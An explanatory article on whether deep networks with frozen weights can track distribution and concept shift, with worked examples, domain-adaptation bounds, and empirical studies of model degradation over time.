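# Can deep networks with fixed weights follow changing dependencies in their data?

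## What a trained network fixes and what can change around it

A deep neural network is a layered mathematical function that turns an input, such as an image or a patient's record, into an output, such as a label or a forecast. Its behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable constants called weights. A computer sets the weights by working through past examples, and in most applications they then stay fixed while the network is in use. Meanwhile, conditions around the network change as hospitals replace their scanners, spammers rewrite their messages, and shoppers change their habits. Whether a network with fixed weights can keep predicting well depends on what changes and on whether any information about the change reaches the network.

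### Weights, loss and the train-then-test pattern

Each layer of a network multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function. The resulting numbers are called activations. The weights are learned during training and are called frozen if they are left unchanged afterwards. Activations still vary with the input, so a network with frozen weights can respond differently to different inputs.

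Training needs a measure of error. A loss function L(y, f(x, w)) compares the true answer y for an input x with the output of the network f under weights w. Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, set out the standard account of what training is for. The goal is a low risk, meaning the expected loss over all the data that might turn up:

R(w) = ∫ L(y, f(x, w)) dP(x, y)

Nobody knows the distribution P(x, y), so the trainer minimizes the average loss over n past examples instead:

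E(w) = (1/n) Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ, w))

This substitution is empirical risk minimization (ERM). It works when the average loss on the examples approaches the true risk for all settings of the weights at once as n grows, and Vapnik gives bounds on how fast that happens. The bounds hold for any P, provided the same P produces both the training examples and all later data, so they don't cover changes in P. Vapnik calls P(x) and P(y|x) "fixed but unknown".

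Ordinary practice also assumes that later data will come from the same distribution as the training data. Vapnik's example is a five-layer network for reading digits from the US mail, trained on 9,709 examples and tested on 2,007 others. It misread 5.1% of the test digits, while people misread about 2.5%. The 5.1% is a sound estimate of the error rate on mail that resembles the mail in the database. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of an online textbook, treats this assumption as the default in machine learning and gives the example of a cat detector that a company trains once, builds into a cat door and never updates. In this train-then-test pattern, a model is fitted once, checked on held-out data and deployed unchanged. Its held-out score applies to later use only to the extent that the later data come from the old distribution.

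### Which part of the distribution moves

Any difference between the training distribution and the one met in use is a distribution shift. The joint distribution of inputs and targets factors in two ways,

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y),

and the usual types of shift differ in which factor moves.

Under covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y|x) stays the same. The textbook describes a startup that wanted a blood test for a disease of older men and took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could separate the students from the patients almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet, none of which would help with real patients.

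Covariate shift does no harm in the idealised case where a model can represent the true relation exactly. Tian (2024) gives the argument in *Lecture 3*, a set of university lecture notes. At every x, the true parameters have an expected loss (here the negative log-likelihood) at least as low as that of any other parameters. They therefore also have the lowest average loss however the x values are distributed, so they remain optimal when the distribution changes. This need not hold for a model too simple to represent the true relation. If y = x² and the model is a straight line, the best slope is 1 for inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, but 3 for inputs spread evenly between 1 and 2, even though the relation of y to x is the same. Even a flexible network has this problem in practice, because training data provide little information about regions they don't cover.

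Concept shift is a change in P(y|x). It sometimes happens because people redefine the target. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, give the example of sepsis, whose clinical criteria changed from markers of inflammation to markers of organ dysfunction. A patient with the same measurements could now get a different label. According to *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), no model can be robust to arbitrary changes of this kind without some later phase of learning.

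Label shift means that P(y) changes while P(x|y) stays the same, as when a disease becomes rarer but produces the same symptoms in those who have it. Like concept shift, it usually changes P(y|x). Suppose a test is positive for 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones. If half the patients are sick, a positive result means a 90% chance of illness. If one in ten is sick, it means a 50% chance. A frozen network that learned the first figure will still output 90% after the disease becomes rarer.

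Terminology in the literature is inconsistent. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses "concept drift" for any change in P(x, y), including pure covariate shift, which others call virtual drift. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) lists seven names for a change in P(y|x) alone. For questions about frozen weights, it is more helpful to use "concept shift" only for a change in P(y|x), and "concept drift" for such a change over time.

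### How the change arrives

A regime is a period in which the dependencies among the variables stay constant. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) describes a drift by its starting point, its end point and the distance between them, called its width. Sudden drift has zero width, and *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) cites equipment failure and the change in consumer behaviour when COVID-19 arrived as examples. Slower drift can be gradual or incremental. In gradual drift, the old and new regimes overlap for a while, and each example comes from one or the other, with a growing share from the new regime. In incremental drift, there is one regime at a time, and its parameters change slightly at every step.

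Drift can also recur, meaning that an earlier regime returns. This is the most promising case for a frozen network, because its training data may already contain that regime. The textbook mentions a recommender that works well in winter but keeps offering Santa hats long after Christmas. If the date were among its inputs and the training data covered a few full years, seasonal demand would be a stable function of product and date, and the weights would not need to change. Lu and colleagues note that research on recurring drift concentrates on quickly finding the best match among past concepts. For a frozen network, finding that match depends on whether the input contains enough information to tell the regimes apart.

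### A changed correlation and a changed dependency

The data can change in how the inputs correlate with one another or in how the target depends on the inputs. These two changes are easy to confuse. A small example shows the difference between them and how the first can turn into the second.

Let y = x₁ + x₂, where both inputs have mean zero and variance 1, and their correlation is ρ. A linear model that sees both inputs predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with expected squared error

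(1 − w₁)² + (1 − w₂)² + 2ρ(1 − w₁)(1 − w₂).

The weights (1, 1) make this zero for any ρ, so the frozen model stays exactly right even if the correlation changes from strongly positive to strongly negative. This is covariate shift with a model that can represent the true function.

Now hide x₂. The model predicts wx₁, and its expected squared error is

(1 − w)² + 1 + 2ρ(1 − w).

Setting the derivative to zero gives w = 1 + ρ, with a remaining error of 1 − ρ². The best weight now depends on the correlation, because it must also account for the part of x₂ that can be predicted from x₁. A model trained at ρ = 0.8 learns the weight 1.8.

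| Correlation ρ | Best weight on x₁ | Error with the best weight | Error with the weight frozen at 1.8 | Error of always predicting zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 3.6 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.64 | 2.0 |
| −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.36 | 2.92 | 0.4 |

At ρ = −0.8, the right weight is 0.2, and the frozen model's error rises from 0.36 to 2.92, about seven times the error from ignoring x₁. A deeper network would not help. If the inputs are jointly Gaussian, the best prediction of y from x₁ is exactly (1 + ρ)x₁, so no single function of x₁ can be optimal in both regimes.

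x₁ has the same normal distribution in every row of the table, so an engineer who monitored the model's input would see no sign of trouble. Only the true values of y reveal the change, which fits the remark in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* that changes in P(y|x) typically take labelled data to detect. The rule that produces y is also the same in every row, so this is concept shift only for someone who sees x₁ but not the other input.

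Besides seeing both inputs, the network needs training data in which they sometimes differ. If x₁ and x₂ were identical throughout training (ρ = 1), the weights (2, 0) would fit as perfectly as (1, 1). If the correlation then fell to −0.8, the weights (1, 1) would still give no error, but (2, 0) would give an error of 3.6.

In *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026) prove general results that cover the example. They use structural causal models, in which each variable is a function of its direct causes plus independent noise. If the mechanism behind one variable changes but the mechanism behind the target y does not, the distribution of y given all its direct causes stays the same, though the distribution of y given only some of the variables may change. In their medical illustration, the hidden variable is disease severity. Sicker patients are more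 likely to get a treatment and less likely to recover, so a change in the mix of severity alters the observed link between treatment and recovery, even though the treatment's effect on each patient stays the same.

In practice, we can't tell from the data which of these has happened. According to Butler and colleagues, a shift in P(y|x) can come from a changed mechanism, a hidden common cause whose distribution moved, or biased selection of who gets recorded, and all three produce the same statistical pattern. They imagine a sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. Investigators see that the inputs are distributed differently, diagnose covariate shift and reweight the training examples to match, but this helps little. The hospitals use different monitors, which give different readings for the same patient, so the fix is to calibrate the equipment.

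How often hidden variables matter probably depends on the kind of data. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024) states that shifts in P(x) are prevalent in computer vision, where human labels are consistent from image to image, while shifts in P(y|x) are prevalent in tabular data because of missing variables and hidden confounders. This seems right as a rule of thumb, since a photograph of a cat contains nearly everything needed to label it, whereas a row in a loan file leaves out most of what decides whether the borrower repays. Using the model can make the problem worse. In the textbook's example, if sneakers are associated with default in the training data and a bank starts lending to everyone in Oxford shoes, applicants will soon all wear Oxfords without being any more likely to repay.

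Barboza and colleagues also simulated such changes. They ran a decision tree on streams of 20,000 examples with a drift every 2,000. The tree predicted each example before learning from its label. When they changed how one input was generated from the others, accuracy dropped, then recovered as the tree saw examples from the new regime. They suspect that in some runs the inputs had only moved into regions the tree had not seen before, so not all the drops reflect concept shift. The tree recovered because new labels changed it, and a network with fixed weights cannot be changed this way.

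### The strong claim, and what would refute it

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmark of abstract puzzles, argues more broadly in his textbook *Deep Learning with Python* that a trained network is a curve fitted to past data and so amounts to a database. Because the parameters freeze when training ends, the database is static, and people can only look things up in it. He writes that such models have "zero ability to recombine what they know at test time". In his view, they handle variation that their makers anticipated and sampled densely, such as new camera angles, but fail beyond it. For example, an image classifier with no sofas in its training data labels a leopard-print sofa a leopard. He extends this argument to large language models, holding that when they appear to learn from examples in a prompt, they are retrieving functions memorized in training.

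Chollet qualifies the claim. He considers recurrent networks, which apply the same transformation repeatedly and carry a state from step to step, slightly less limited. He also exempts systems that adapt during the test by adjusting some weights on the task's examples or by searching through many candidate solutions. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a model that uses heavy computation on each problem, scored 76% on the 2019 version of ARC-AGI and then 88% at a cost of over $20,000 per task. Chollet called this the first sign of genuine fluid intelligence in an AI model. In *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported that Anthropic's model of that name scored 97.5% on the same version.

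High scores on an old public benchmark are weak evidence about what frozen weights can do, because developers can see the style of task coming and train for it. Chollet's stricter standard requires tasks that the system was not trained for and that its creators could not have anticipated. The weights should also stay fixed during the test, and the input should contain the information needed to solve the task. Without that information, failure proves nothing about frozen weights. In the one-input model, for example, no predictor of any kind could discover that ρ had changed if it were given x₁ but no recent values of y.

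The same example can provide a fair test of the strong claim. One could train a network only on regimes with ρ between 0.5 and 0.9, giving it the last few hundred pairs of x₁ and y as input along with the current x₁. One would then freeze the weights and change ρ to −0.8. If the predictions settle near 0.2 times x₁, the network is applying a dependency that no training regime contained, and the strong claim is false for that network. A fixed rule can produce these predictions because the average of x₁y over recent pairs estimates 1 + ρ, and multiplying this average by the new x₁ follows the correlation as it changes. Experiments are needed to show whether trained networks learn to apply such rules to examples in their input (in-context learning), and how far outside their training range the rules still work.

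The averaging rule may itself be something the network stored and merely retrieved, as a defender of the claim could argue, but this makes the claim much weaker. The rule is a procedure for estimating the current dependency rather than a dependency itself, and a network that has stored it can follow changes that its training data never contained.

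## What one fixed function of the input can represent

If its input contains no recent labelled pairs, a network with fixed weights is a fixed function of the current input alone, so it gives the same output for the same input at any time. It can apply different dependencies at different times only if the input indicates which one holds.

### One weight for two regimes

Suppose the hidden-variable model has to work in two equally common regimes, one with ρ = 0.8 and the other with ρ = −0.8. It sees x₁, but neither x₂ nor the regime. Averaging the earlier formula for its expected squared error over the two regimes cancels the term with ρ, which leaves

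(1 − w)² + 1.

The best single weight is therefore 1.0, with an error of 1.0. A model that also received the regime as an input could use a weight of 1.8 in one regime and 0.2 in the other, and its error would be 0.36 in both.

The difference of 0.64 is the extra error from not knowing the regime. It equals the squared distance between the compromise weight and either correct weight, (1.8 − 1.0)², multiplied by the variance of x₁, which is 1. As before, a deeper network can't help if the inputs are Gaussian. No value of x₁ makes one regime more likely than the other, so the best prediction is the average of 1.8x₁ and 0.2x₁.

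If one regime is more common than the other, the compromise weight is closer to the best weight for the common regime. With 90% of the training data from ρ = 0.8, the best single weight is 1.64. The error is then 0.39 in the common regime and 2.43 in the rare one, for an average of 0.59. Empirical risk minimization leads to this weight despite the large error in the rare regime because it minimizes only the average.

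### How an input can switch the effective weight

Now add an input r that equals 1 when ρ = 0.8 and −1 when ρ = −0.8. The ideal prediction becomes

(1 + 0.8r)x₁ = x₁ + 0.8rx₁.

Adding r to a linear model does not help, because y averages zero in both regimes and so r alone does not predict it. Adding the product rx₁ does help, because it lets the weight on x₁ depend on r.

A small network can compute this product. For r = ±1 and any x₁ between −5 and 5, which covers all but about one in two million draws from a standard normal distribution,

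rx₁ = |x₁ + 5r| − 5.

The rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common nonlinear function in deep networks, replaces negative numbers with zero. The absolute value of u is ReLU(u) + ReLU(−u), so two such units produce rx₁ and two more pass x₁ through. This four-unit network reaches an error of 0.36 with fixed weights.

Real clues to the regime are rarely perfect. If the clue r is correct with probability q, the lowest possible error is 1 − 0.64(2q − 1)².

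| How often r is right | Weight on x₁ when r = 1 | Weight on x₁ when r = −1 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 75% | 1.40 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 90% | 1.64 | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| 100% | 1.80 | 0.20 | 0.36 |

A clue that is right three times out of four removes only a quarter of the avoidable error. The clue must also indicate the same weight after training as it did during training. If r were always right in training and always wrong afterwards, the network would apply the weight 1.8 where 0.2 is correct, and its error there would be 2.92. In the earlier sepsis example, the make of the monitor would be a good clue until the hospital bought a make that was not in the training data.

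Many large networks do this kind of switching with mixture-of-experts layers. Such a layer consists of several subnetworks, the experts, and a gate that computes a share for each expert from the input. The layer's output is the sum of the experts' outputs, each multiplied by its share. If the experts are 1.8x₁ and 0.2x₁, a gate that receives r can give the right one a share close to 1. If r carries no information about which expert is right, the best gate gives each a share of one half, and the weight on x₁ is again the compromise value of 1.0.

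Attention layers, the main component of transformers, also compute mixing proportions from the input. Fixed matrices turn each item of the input, such as a word, into three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The layer scores how well one item's query matches every item's key, converts the scores into positive shares that add up to 1, and uses those shares to average the values. For example, if two items have values 1.8x₁ and 0.2x₁ and scores 3r and −3r, their shares at r = 1 are about 0.998 and 0.002, so the effective weight on x₁ is about 1.796. At r = −1 the shares swap, and the weight is about 0.204.

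In all of these designs, the rule that turns the clue into a weight is fixed after training, and training constrains it only at the clue values in the training data. The mixture of experts and the four-unit network fit that data equally well, but at r = 0, which never occurred in training, the mixture of experts might predict 1.0 for x₁ = 1, while the four-unit network would predict −2.2.

A more drastic design is a hypernetwork, a network that generates the weights of another network. Cai and Ye (2025), in *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data*, judge it too costly and too prone to overfitting for tables whose dependencies change over time. They use a small network that reads the timestamp t and produces three numbers for each input xᵢ. The modulated input is

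x̃ᵢ = γᵢ(t) · YJ(xᵢ; λᵢ(t)) + βᵢ(t),

where γ stretches the input, β shifts it, and YJ (the Yeo–Johnson transformation) makes its distribution more or less lopsided. In the example with two regimes, a γ of 1.8 or 0.2 would be enough. One of their motivating cases is salary, where the same figure may count as a high income in one year and an ordinary one ten years later. They also built an artificial dataset whose two classes overlap when all periods are pooled. An ordinary network found no valid boundary between the classes, whereas a network with one modulation step at its input moved the boundary from period to period.

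### What no function of the inputs can detect

If nothing in the input differs between regimes, more elaborate gates don't help. Suppose there are two possible futures with the same distribution of inputs. In one, every yes-or-no label stays as it was in training, and in the other every label flips. Any method that uses only the old labelled data and the new unlabelled inputs receives the same information in both futures, so it produces the same classifier. Each of the classifier's predictions is correct in exactly one future, so its two error rates add up to 1 and at least one of them is 50% or higher.

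Collecting a large batch of new inputs doesn't change this. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) explains that any statistic computed from the inputs keeps the same distribution as long as P(x) stays the same, even if P(y|x) changes. When its evaluation changed only P(y|x), every label-free warning measure showed exactly zero change.

Alarms that use no labels for the new data can be valuable when the inputs shift too. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) briefly retrain the last part of a model to contradict its original predictions on a new batch while staying correct on some labelled reference examples. If this is unusually easy, the batch probably differs from the old data. On six of the seven datasets where accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points, the better of two versions caught at least 99%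 of the shifted batches, at a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms. It also raised an alarm on at least 98% of batches from a bank marketing dataset with a loss of 4.4 points, which they class as benign. They place concept shift outside the method's scope.

Assuming that the labelling rule stays the same is not enough either. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) examine three assumptions: that the old and new inputs are similarly distributed, that some available classifier works well on both, and that P(y|x) is unchanged. They prove that if either of the first two is dropped, the other two can't guarantee success for any method that lacks labelled examples from the new distribution.

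A made-up example shows how the third assumption can hold without helping. Suppose the training inputs are the even numbers from 1 to 100 and the later inputs are the odd ones. The label is 1 for even numbers above 50 and odd numbers below 50, and 0 otherwise. This rule covers every number, so P(y|x) never changes, and a classifier that uses one cutoff can hardly distinguish the two sets of inputs. But a classifier that learns to label numbers above 50 as 1 gets every training input right and every later input wrong. Reweighting the training examples to resemble the later inputs would not reliably help. The same theorems include pairs of tasks that look identical in the available data, but reweighting greatly improves the result in one and makes it much worse in the other.

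### The domain adaptation bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, turn these conditions into a limit on the error of a classifier after a shift. They call the training conditions the source and the later conditions the target. For any classifier h in a class H, let ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) be its error rates on each. Leaving aside sampling error,

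ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d + λ.

The source error ε_S(h) is what training tries to reduce and what an ordinary held-out test estimates.

The divergence d compares only the inputs, so unlabelled samples are enough to estimate it. Any two classifiers in H disagree at some rate on source inputs and at some rate on target inputs, and d is twice the largest difference between these two rates over all pairs of classifiers. It is zero if the source and target inputs have the same distribution.

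The last term, λ, is the lowest value of ε_S + ε_T that any single classifier in H can reach. It depends on the target labels, so unlabelled data are not enough to determine it.

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree, so ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(h*) plus their rate of disagreement. That rate is at most ½d higher on the target than on the source. On the source, the two can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

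A changed dependency increases λ. If P(x) stays the same but the labels flip for a fraction p of the inputs, then d = 0. Every classifier is wrong about each flipped input on either the source or the target, so λ is at least p, and it equals p if H contains the old rule. A classifier that was perfect in training then has a target error of exactly p, which equals the bound. With p = 0.3, a network can go from no errors to 30% errors even though comparing the inputs would reveal no change.

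Another theorem in the same paper has an explicit term for the difference between the source and target labelling rules. Ben-David and colleagues expected this difference to be small in practice and concentrated on measuring the divergence. Their expectation is reasonable for their example of spam filtering if users mostly agree on what spam is, but it is less safe for tables with missing variables. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) likewise concludes from the bounds it reviews that even zero divergence between the inputs may not be enough for adaptation.

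A large λ doesn't always mean that the best classifier has changed, because noise also increases λ. Suppose the model with x₁ alone predicts only the sign of y. In both regimes the best guess is the sign of x₁. This guess is wrong about 10% of the time at ρ = 0.8 and about 40% at ρ = −0.8, so λ is about 0.5. A frozen classifier's error would quadruple after the change, and retraining it on x₁ would not reduce that error.

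The bound is better as an explanation than as a forecast. With a finite sample of m′ unlabelled inputs from each side, it has a further term,

4√[(2V log(2m′) + log(2/δ)) / m′],

where V is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class H is, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. For V = 10, m′ = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this term alone is about 0.57. Deep networks have a far larger V, so the total usually exceeds 1 and rules nothing out. The bound in this form also applies only to classification error, and other losses need other versions.

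### When more data from the old regime helps

More training data normally lowers the source error, but after a concept shift it may raise the target error. In *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift*, Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn worked out when this happens for ridge regression, a linear fit with a penalty on large coefficients, which they tuned for the training distribution. Let β be the vector of true coefficients during training and β′ the vector after the shift. They describe the shift by κ, the length of β′ divided by the length of β, and θ, the angle between the two vectors.

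With no data, the fitted model predicts zero for every input. With unlimited data, it recovers β exactly. If all inputs have the same variance and are uncorrelated, the error after the shift, beyond unavoidable noise, is

κ²‖β‖² with no data, and (1 − 2κ cos θ + κ²)‖β‖² with unlimited data.

The second is smaller only if κ cos θ > ½. Adding old data always reduces the error above this threshold and always increases it below. The amount of noise affects how fast the error changes but not the threshold.

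In the one-input example, the learned weight is 1.8, so training at ρ = 0.8 remains worthwhile as long as the new correct weight is above half of that, 0.9, which means ρ > −0.1. This agrees with the earlier table's comparison between the frozen model and a constant prediction of zero.

The pattern is more complicated when inputs differ in variance, because a model needs more examples to learn the effects of inputs that vary little. If the dependency on these low-variance inputs changes strongly, the error first falls and then rises as the model gets more training data. If the dependency on the inputs that vary most changes, the error can rise first and then fall.

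Nguyen and colleagues found a similar effect in linear classifiers trained on 10,000 to 60,000 images of handwritten digits or clothing. They shuffled the lower-variance components among the test images, which broke the link between those components and the labels. When few components kept their link, the classifiers trained on more images were less accurate. Because the classifiers were linear and the change was abrupt, the exact threshold probably doesn't carry over to deep networks or gradual drift. The theory also concerns data from a single old regime, whereas a network trained on data from several regimes can learn how a clue such as r relates to the dependency.

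### Time as the clue

Most records have a timestamp, so time is the easiest clue to get. As with the seasonal recommender above, a network with fixed weights can use the date to follow a dependency that recurs every year.

The form of the date matters. As a single growing number, it places 31 December and the following 1 January close together but puts two successive Januaries far apart. Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, instead use pairs of waves,

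sin(2πkt/T) and cos(2πkt/T), for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on,

with the period T set to a year, a month, a week and a day. For k = 1, each pair gives a position on a circle, so the same date in two years has nearly the same position. Larger values of k allow sharper changes within a cycle. By Fourier's theory, sums of such waves can approximate any continuous repeating pattern. A trainable layer combines the waves, and an optional trend input, the timestamp rescaled to a standard range, represents steady change.

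They tested this embedding on TabReD, a benchmark of eight tabular datasets with timestamps. The table gives the average change in performance relative to the same model without a timestamp. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a plain layered network. MLP-PLR adds a learned periodic encoding of every numerical input, and ModernNCA predicts from the most similar training examples.

| Form of the timestamp | MLP | MLP-PLR | ModernNCA | Average |
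|---|---|---|---|---|
| One number | −0.04% | −0.06% | −0.04% | −0.05% |
| Six numbers, from year to second | −0.70% | −0.15% | −0.32% | −0.39% |
| Learned periodic encoding | +0.70% | +0.01% | +0.02% | +0.25% |
| Fourier embedding | +1.31% | +0.01% | +0.30% | +0.54% |

The modulation method, which rescales the inputs according to the date, raised the MLP's performance on the same benchmark by 2.09%. Modulating only the raw inputs raised it by 1.83%, so most of the benefit came from rescaling the inputs before the network combined them.

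These gains are small. Even with modulation, the MLP had an average rank of 11.0 among the methods that Cai and Ye compared, while CatBoost, an ensemble of decision trees, averaged 4.4 without a time embedding. But modulation improved the average rank of TabM, a stronger network that averages many predictions, from 7.3 to 3.5, the best in the comparison. The gains are probably small because much of the drift in these datasets doesn't follow the calendar, or because other inputs already reveal it.

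### Predicting beyond the training period

The waves repeat, so their values next March will be nearly the same as last March. Training data covering several full years therefore include such values, but data from January to June leave out the autumn part of the yearly cycle. Missing values are a bigger problem for the trend input, since every date after deployment is later than every date in training.

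Adding time as an input changes the problem from a concept shift into a covariate shift. y can depend on x and t through a single fixed function even if its relation to x alone keeps changing. But all later inputs then lie outside the range of the training data, much as the odd numbers did in the invented example. In the domain adaptation bound, the divergence becomes the problem instead of λ. For any class of classifiers flexible enough to distinguish the later dates from the earlier ones, ½d rises to 1, and the bound again guarantees nothing.

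Suppose the correct weight on x₁ falls from 1.8 to 1.4 over two years of training data. If the weight keeps falling in a straight line, it will be 1.0 after two more years. If the fall is half of a four-year cycle, the weight will be back at 1.8 by then. Both patterns may fit the noisy training data equally well, in which case the network's predictions for later years depend on its design.

A network of ReLU units computes a function made of flat pieces joined at bends. Past the last bend, its output follows a straight line as the trend input grows, with the slope of the final piece. Networks with many inputs often behave differently. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2024) found that as inputs became less like the training data, predictions moved towards a constant close to the best prediction for the training data that ignores the input.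 The pattern held on eight image and text datasets with three loss functions, but not for inputs designed to fool the network.

Researchers have traced how trained networks behave on unfamiliar inputs to the way signals pass through the layers. A trained network's weights respond mainly to the directions in which familiar inputs vary. Unfamiliar inputs match these directions less well, so their signals shrink from layer to layer, and the constants that each layer adds come to dominate the output.

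In the one-input example, the constant would be zero, the average of y. Predicting zero is close to the best possible at ρ = −0.8, but at ρ = 0.8 its error is ten times the lowest possible. The experiments used inputs with very many dimensions and did not test timestamps, so they don't show whether one unfamiliar date among familiar inputs would have the same effect. A straight-line continuation and a return to the average are both plausible, but neither is based on how the dependency has actually changed.

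Kang and colleagues also used this tendency. They trained classifiers to predict the reward for each choice, with 1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Abstaining is the best choice that doesn't depend on the input, so the network tends to abstain on unfamiliar inputs. This protects against inputs that look new, but if only ρ changes, x₁ looks the same as before and the network keeps answering.

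## How much accuracy frozen models lose over time

Researchers measure how much accuracy a frozen model loses over time by training it on data up to some date and testing it on later data. Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) did this in *Wild-Time* with 13 training methods on six tasks from five datasets. Two of the tasks are recognising the gender of American high-school students in yearbook portraits and classifying land use in satellite pictures. Two others use hospital records to predict whether a patient will die in hospital and whether a patient will be readmitted within 15 days. The last two are sorting HuffPost headlines by topic and arXiv preprints by field.

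The table gives the results for plain ERM. Scores for the training period come from held-out examples. Scores are percentages of correct answers, except for mortality, where they give the chance that the model ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor.

| Task | Training period | Later period | Drop in points | Worst later date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook portraits | 98.0 | 79.5 | 18.5 | 63.1 |
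| Satellite land use | 58.1 | 54.1 | 4.0 | 46.0 |
| Hospital readmission | 73.0 | 61.3 | 11.7 | 59.5 |
| Hospital mortality | 90.9 | 72.9 | 18.0 | 65.8 |
| News headlines | 79.4 | 70.4 | 9.0 | 68.7 |
| arXiv papers | 53.8 | 45.9 | 7.8 | 44.1 |

Yao and colleagues put the average drop at 20%, but the ERM results don't support a figure that high. The six drops in the table average 11.5 points, or 14.6% of the starting score. A bigger problem is that they chose only datasets with a substantial and gradual drop, so their average doesn't show how common such drops are.

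The drop in accuracy varies a lot between tasks. The yearbook model was trained on portraits taken before 1970, and its error rate rose from 2% to 20.5% on later ones. The satellite model lost only 4 points of accuracy, but its test data began right after its training period and covered just two years. The loss doesn't always grow with time. Models for the yearbook task did better on portraits from 1991–1996 than on those from 1981–1986.

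None of the 13 methods consistently beat empirical risk minimization (ERM). Some train on the data in chronological order, which gives the latest examples more influence, and others look for relations that hold in every period. Simply training in chronological order raised the arXiv score from 45.9 to 50.3 but cut the satellite score from 54.1 to 44.3. Even using the later results to pick the best method for each task would have regained only 3.4 of the 11.5 points lost on average.

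### What counts as degradation

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, reported a more alarming number: models degraded in 91% of 128 cases. Each case paired one of 32 datasets with one of four kinds of model, namely ridge regression, random forests, gradient-boosted trees and a neural network. All the pairs had a good initial fit, and none of the datasets had abrupt changes in the target. In 20,000 simulated deployments, Vela and colleagues picked a random date, trained a model on the preceding year and tested it some time later. Their measure was the relative error,

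E_rel = MSE(t + a) / MSE(t),

where MSE is the mean squared error, t the training date and a the model's age. A value of 2 means that the squared error has doubled.

The 91% is hard to interpret because the paper gives no value of E_rel above which a case counts as degraded. In a separate analysis of two datasets, Vela and colleagues call a model accurate while E_rel stays below 2, but they don't connect this limit to the 91%. They describe patterns ranging from slow growth in the error to sudden failure after a long period of good predictions. In some cases, the typical error hardly changed but the gap between good and bad outcomes widened. In others, the error rose and fell with the seasons.

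The 128 cases are also less varied than they look. Of the 32 datasets, 15 record flight delays at US airports and 11 record the share prices of large US companies. Squared error depends on the scale of the target, so unless the share prices are rescaled, a model can seem to age just because the shares became more expensive. If a price doubles and the model's percentage error stays the same, E_rel rises to 4.

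A frozen model is a fixed function, so its expected loss stays constant as long as P(x, y) does. If its error rises and stays high, the distribution has changed, even if a plot of the target looks the same as before. Vela and colleagues conclude that drift in the data cannot fully explain ageing, since some models failed on data that looked stable, but this conclusion holds only for visible drift.

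How much accuracy a model loses after a given change depends on the model and its training data. On one dataset, ridge regression stayed accurate for several years, while a neural network began to degrade after one. The same network's error peaked higher on weather data when it had trained on three months of records instead of a full year, probably because three months leave out most of the seasonal cycle.

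Medical research provides a simpler example with a single training date. *Dyport*, which presents a benchmark for systems that propose undiscovered links between biomedical concepts, trained several systems on data up to 2015 and tested them on each year from 2016 to 2022. Every system performed gradually worse as the years went on.

### Language models and later text

All of these tests compare a model's later score with its earlier one, which can mislead if later data are harder for any model. In the one-input example, a change from ρ = 0.8 to ρ = 0 raises the frozen model's error from 0.36 to 1.64. But a newly fitted model would have an error of 1.00, so only half of the increase comes from the outdated weight.

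Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, avoided this problem by comparing old models with new ones on the same text. They used three large collections of web pages, the longest covering 2013 to 2025, and trained a separate language model with 411 million weights on each year. If L(s, t) is the loss on text from year t of a model trained on year s, the cost of being out of date is

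ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t).

In all three collections, this drop in accuracy was smallest for neighbouring years and grew smoothly as the years got further apart. It was also larger for old models on new text than for new models on old text. One plausible reason is that pages cover past events as well as current ones, but can't cover future ones.

Some of the drift comes from how the text was collected. Common Crawl, the archive behind all three collections, widened its coverage in 2017, and the number of distinct websites doubled in one collection and tripled in the other two. Text written by language models probably added to the drift after 2022, but most of the trends that Thomas and colleagues measured began long before then.

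In an example from *Temporal Generalization* (2025), a model trained once in January 2012 had about 30% higher perplexity on later news than a model updated monthly. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among at each step, so the difference is like choosing among 26 words instead of 20.

Old labelled examples also lose value. Thomas and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 to classify the causes of software vulnerabilities. They trained it either on examples from all earlier years or on the same number from the most recent year alone. Training on the recent examples gave higher accuracy on the following year's vulnerabilities in every comparison, by 2.63 points on average.

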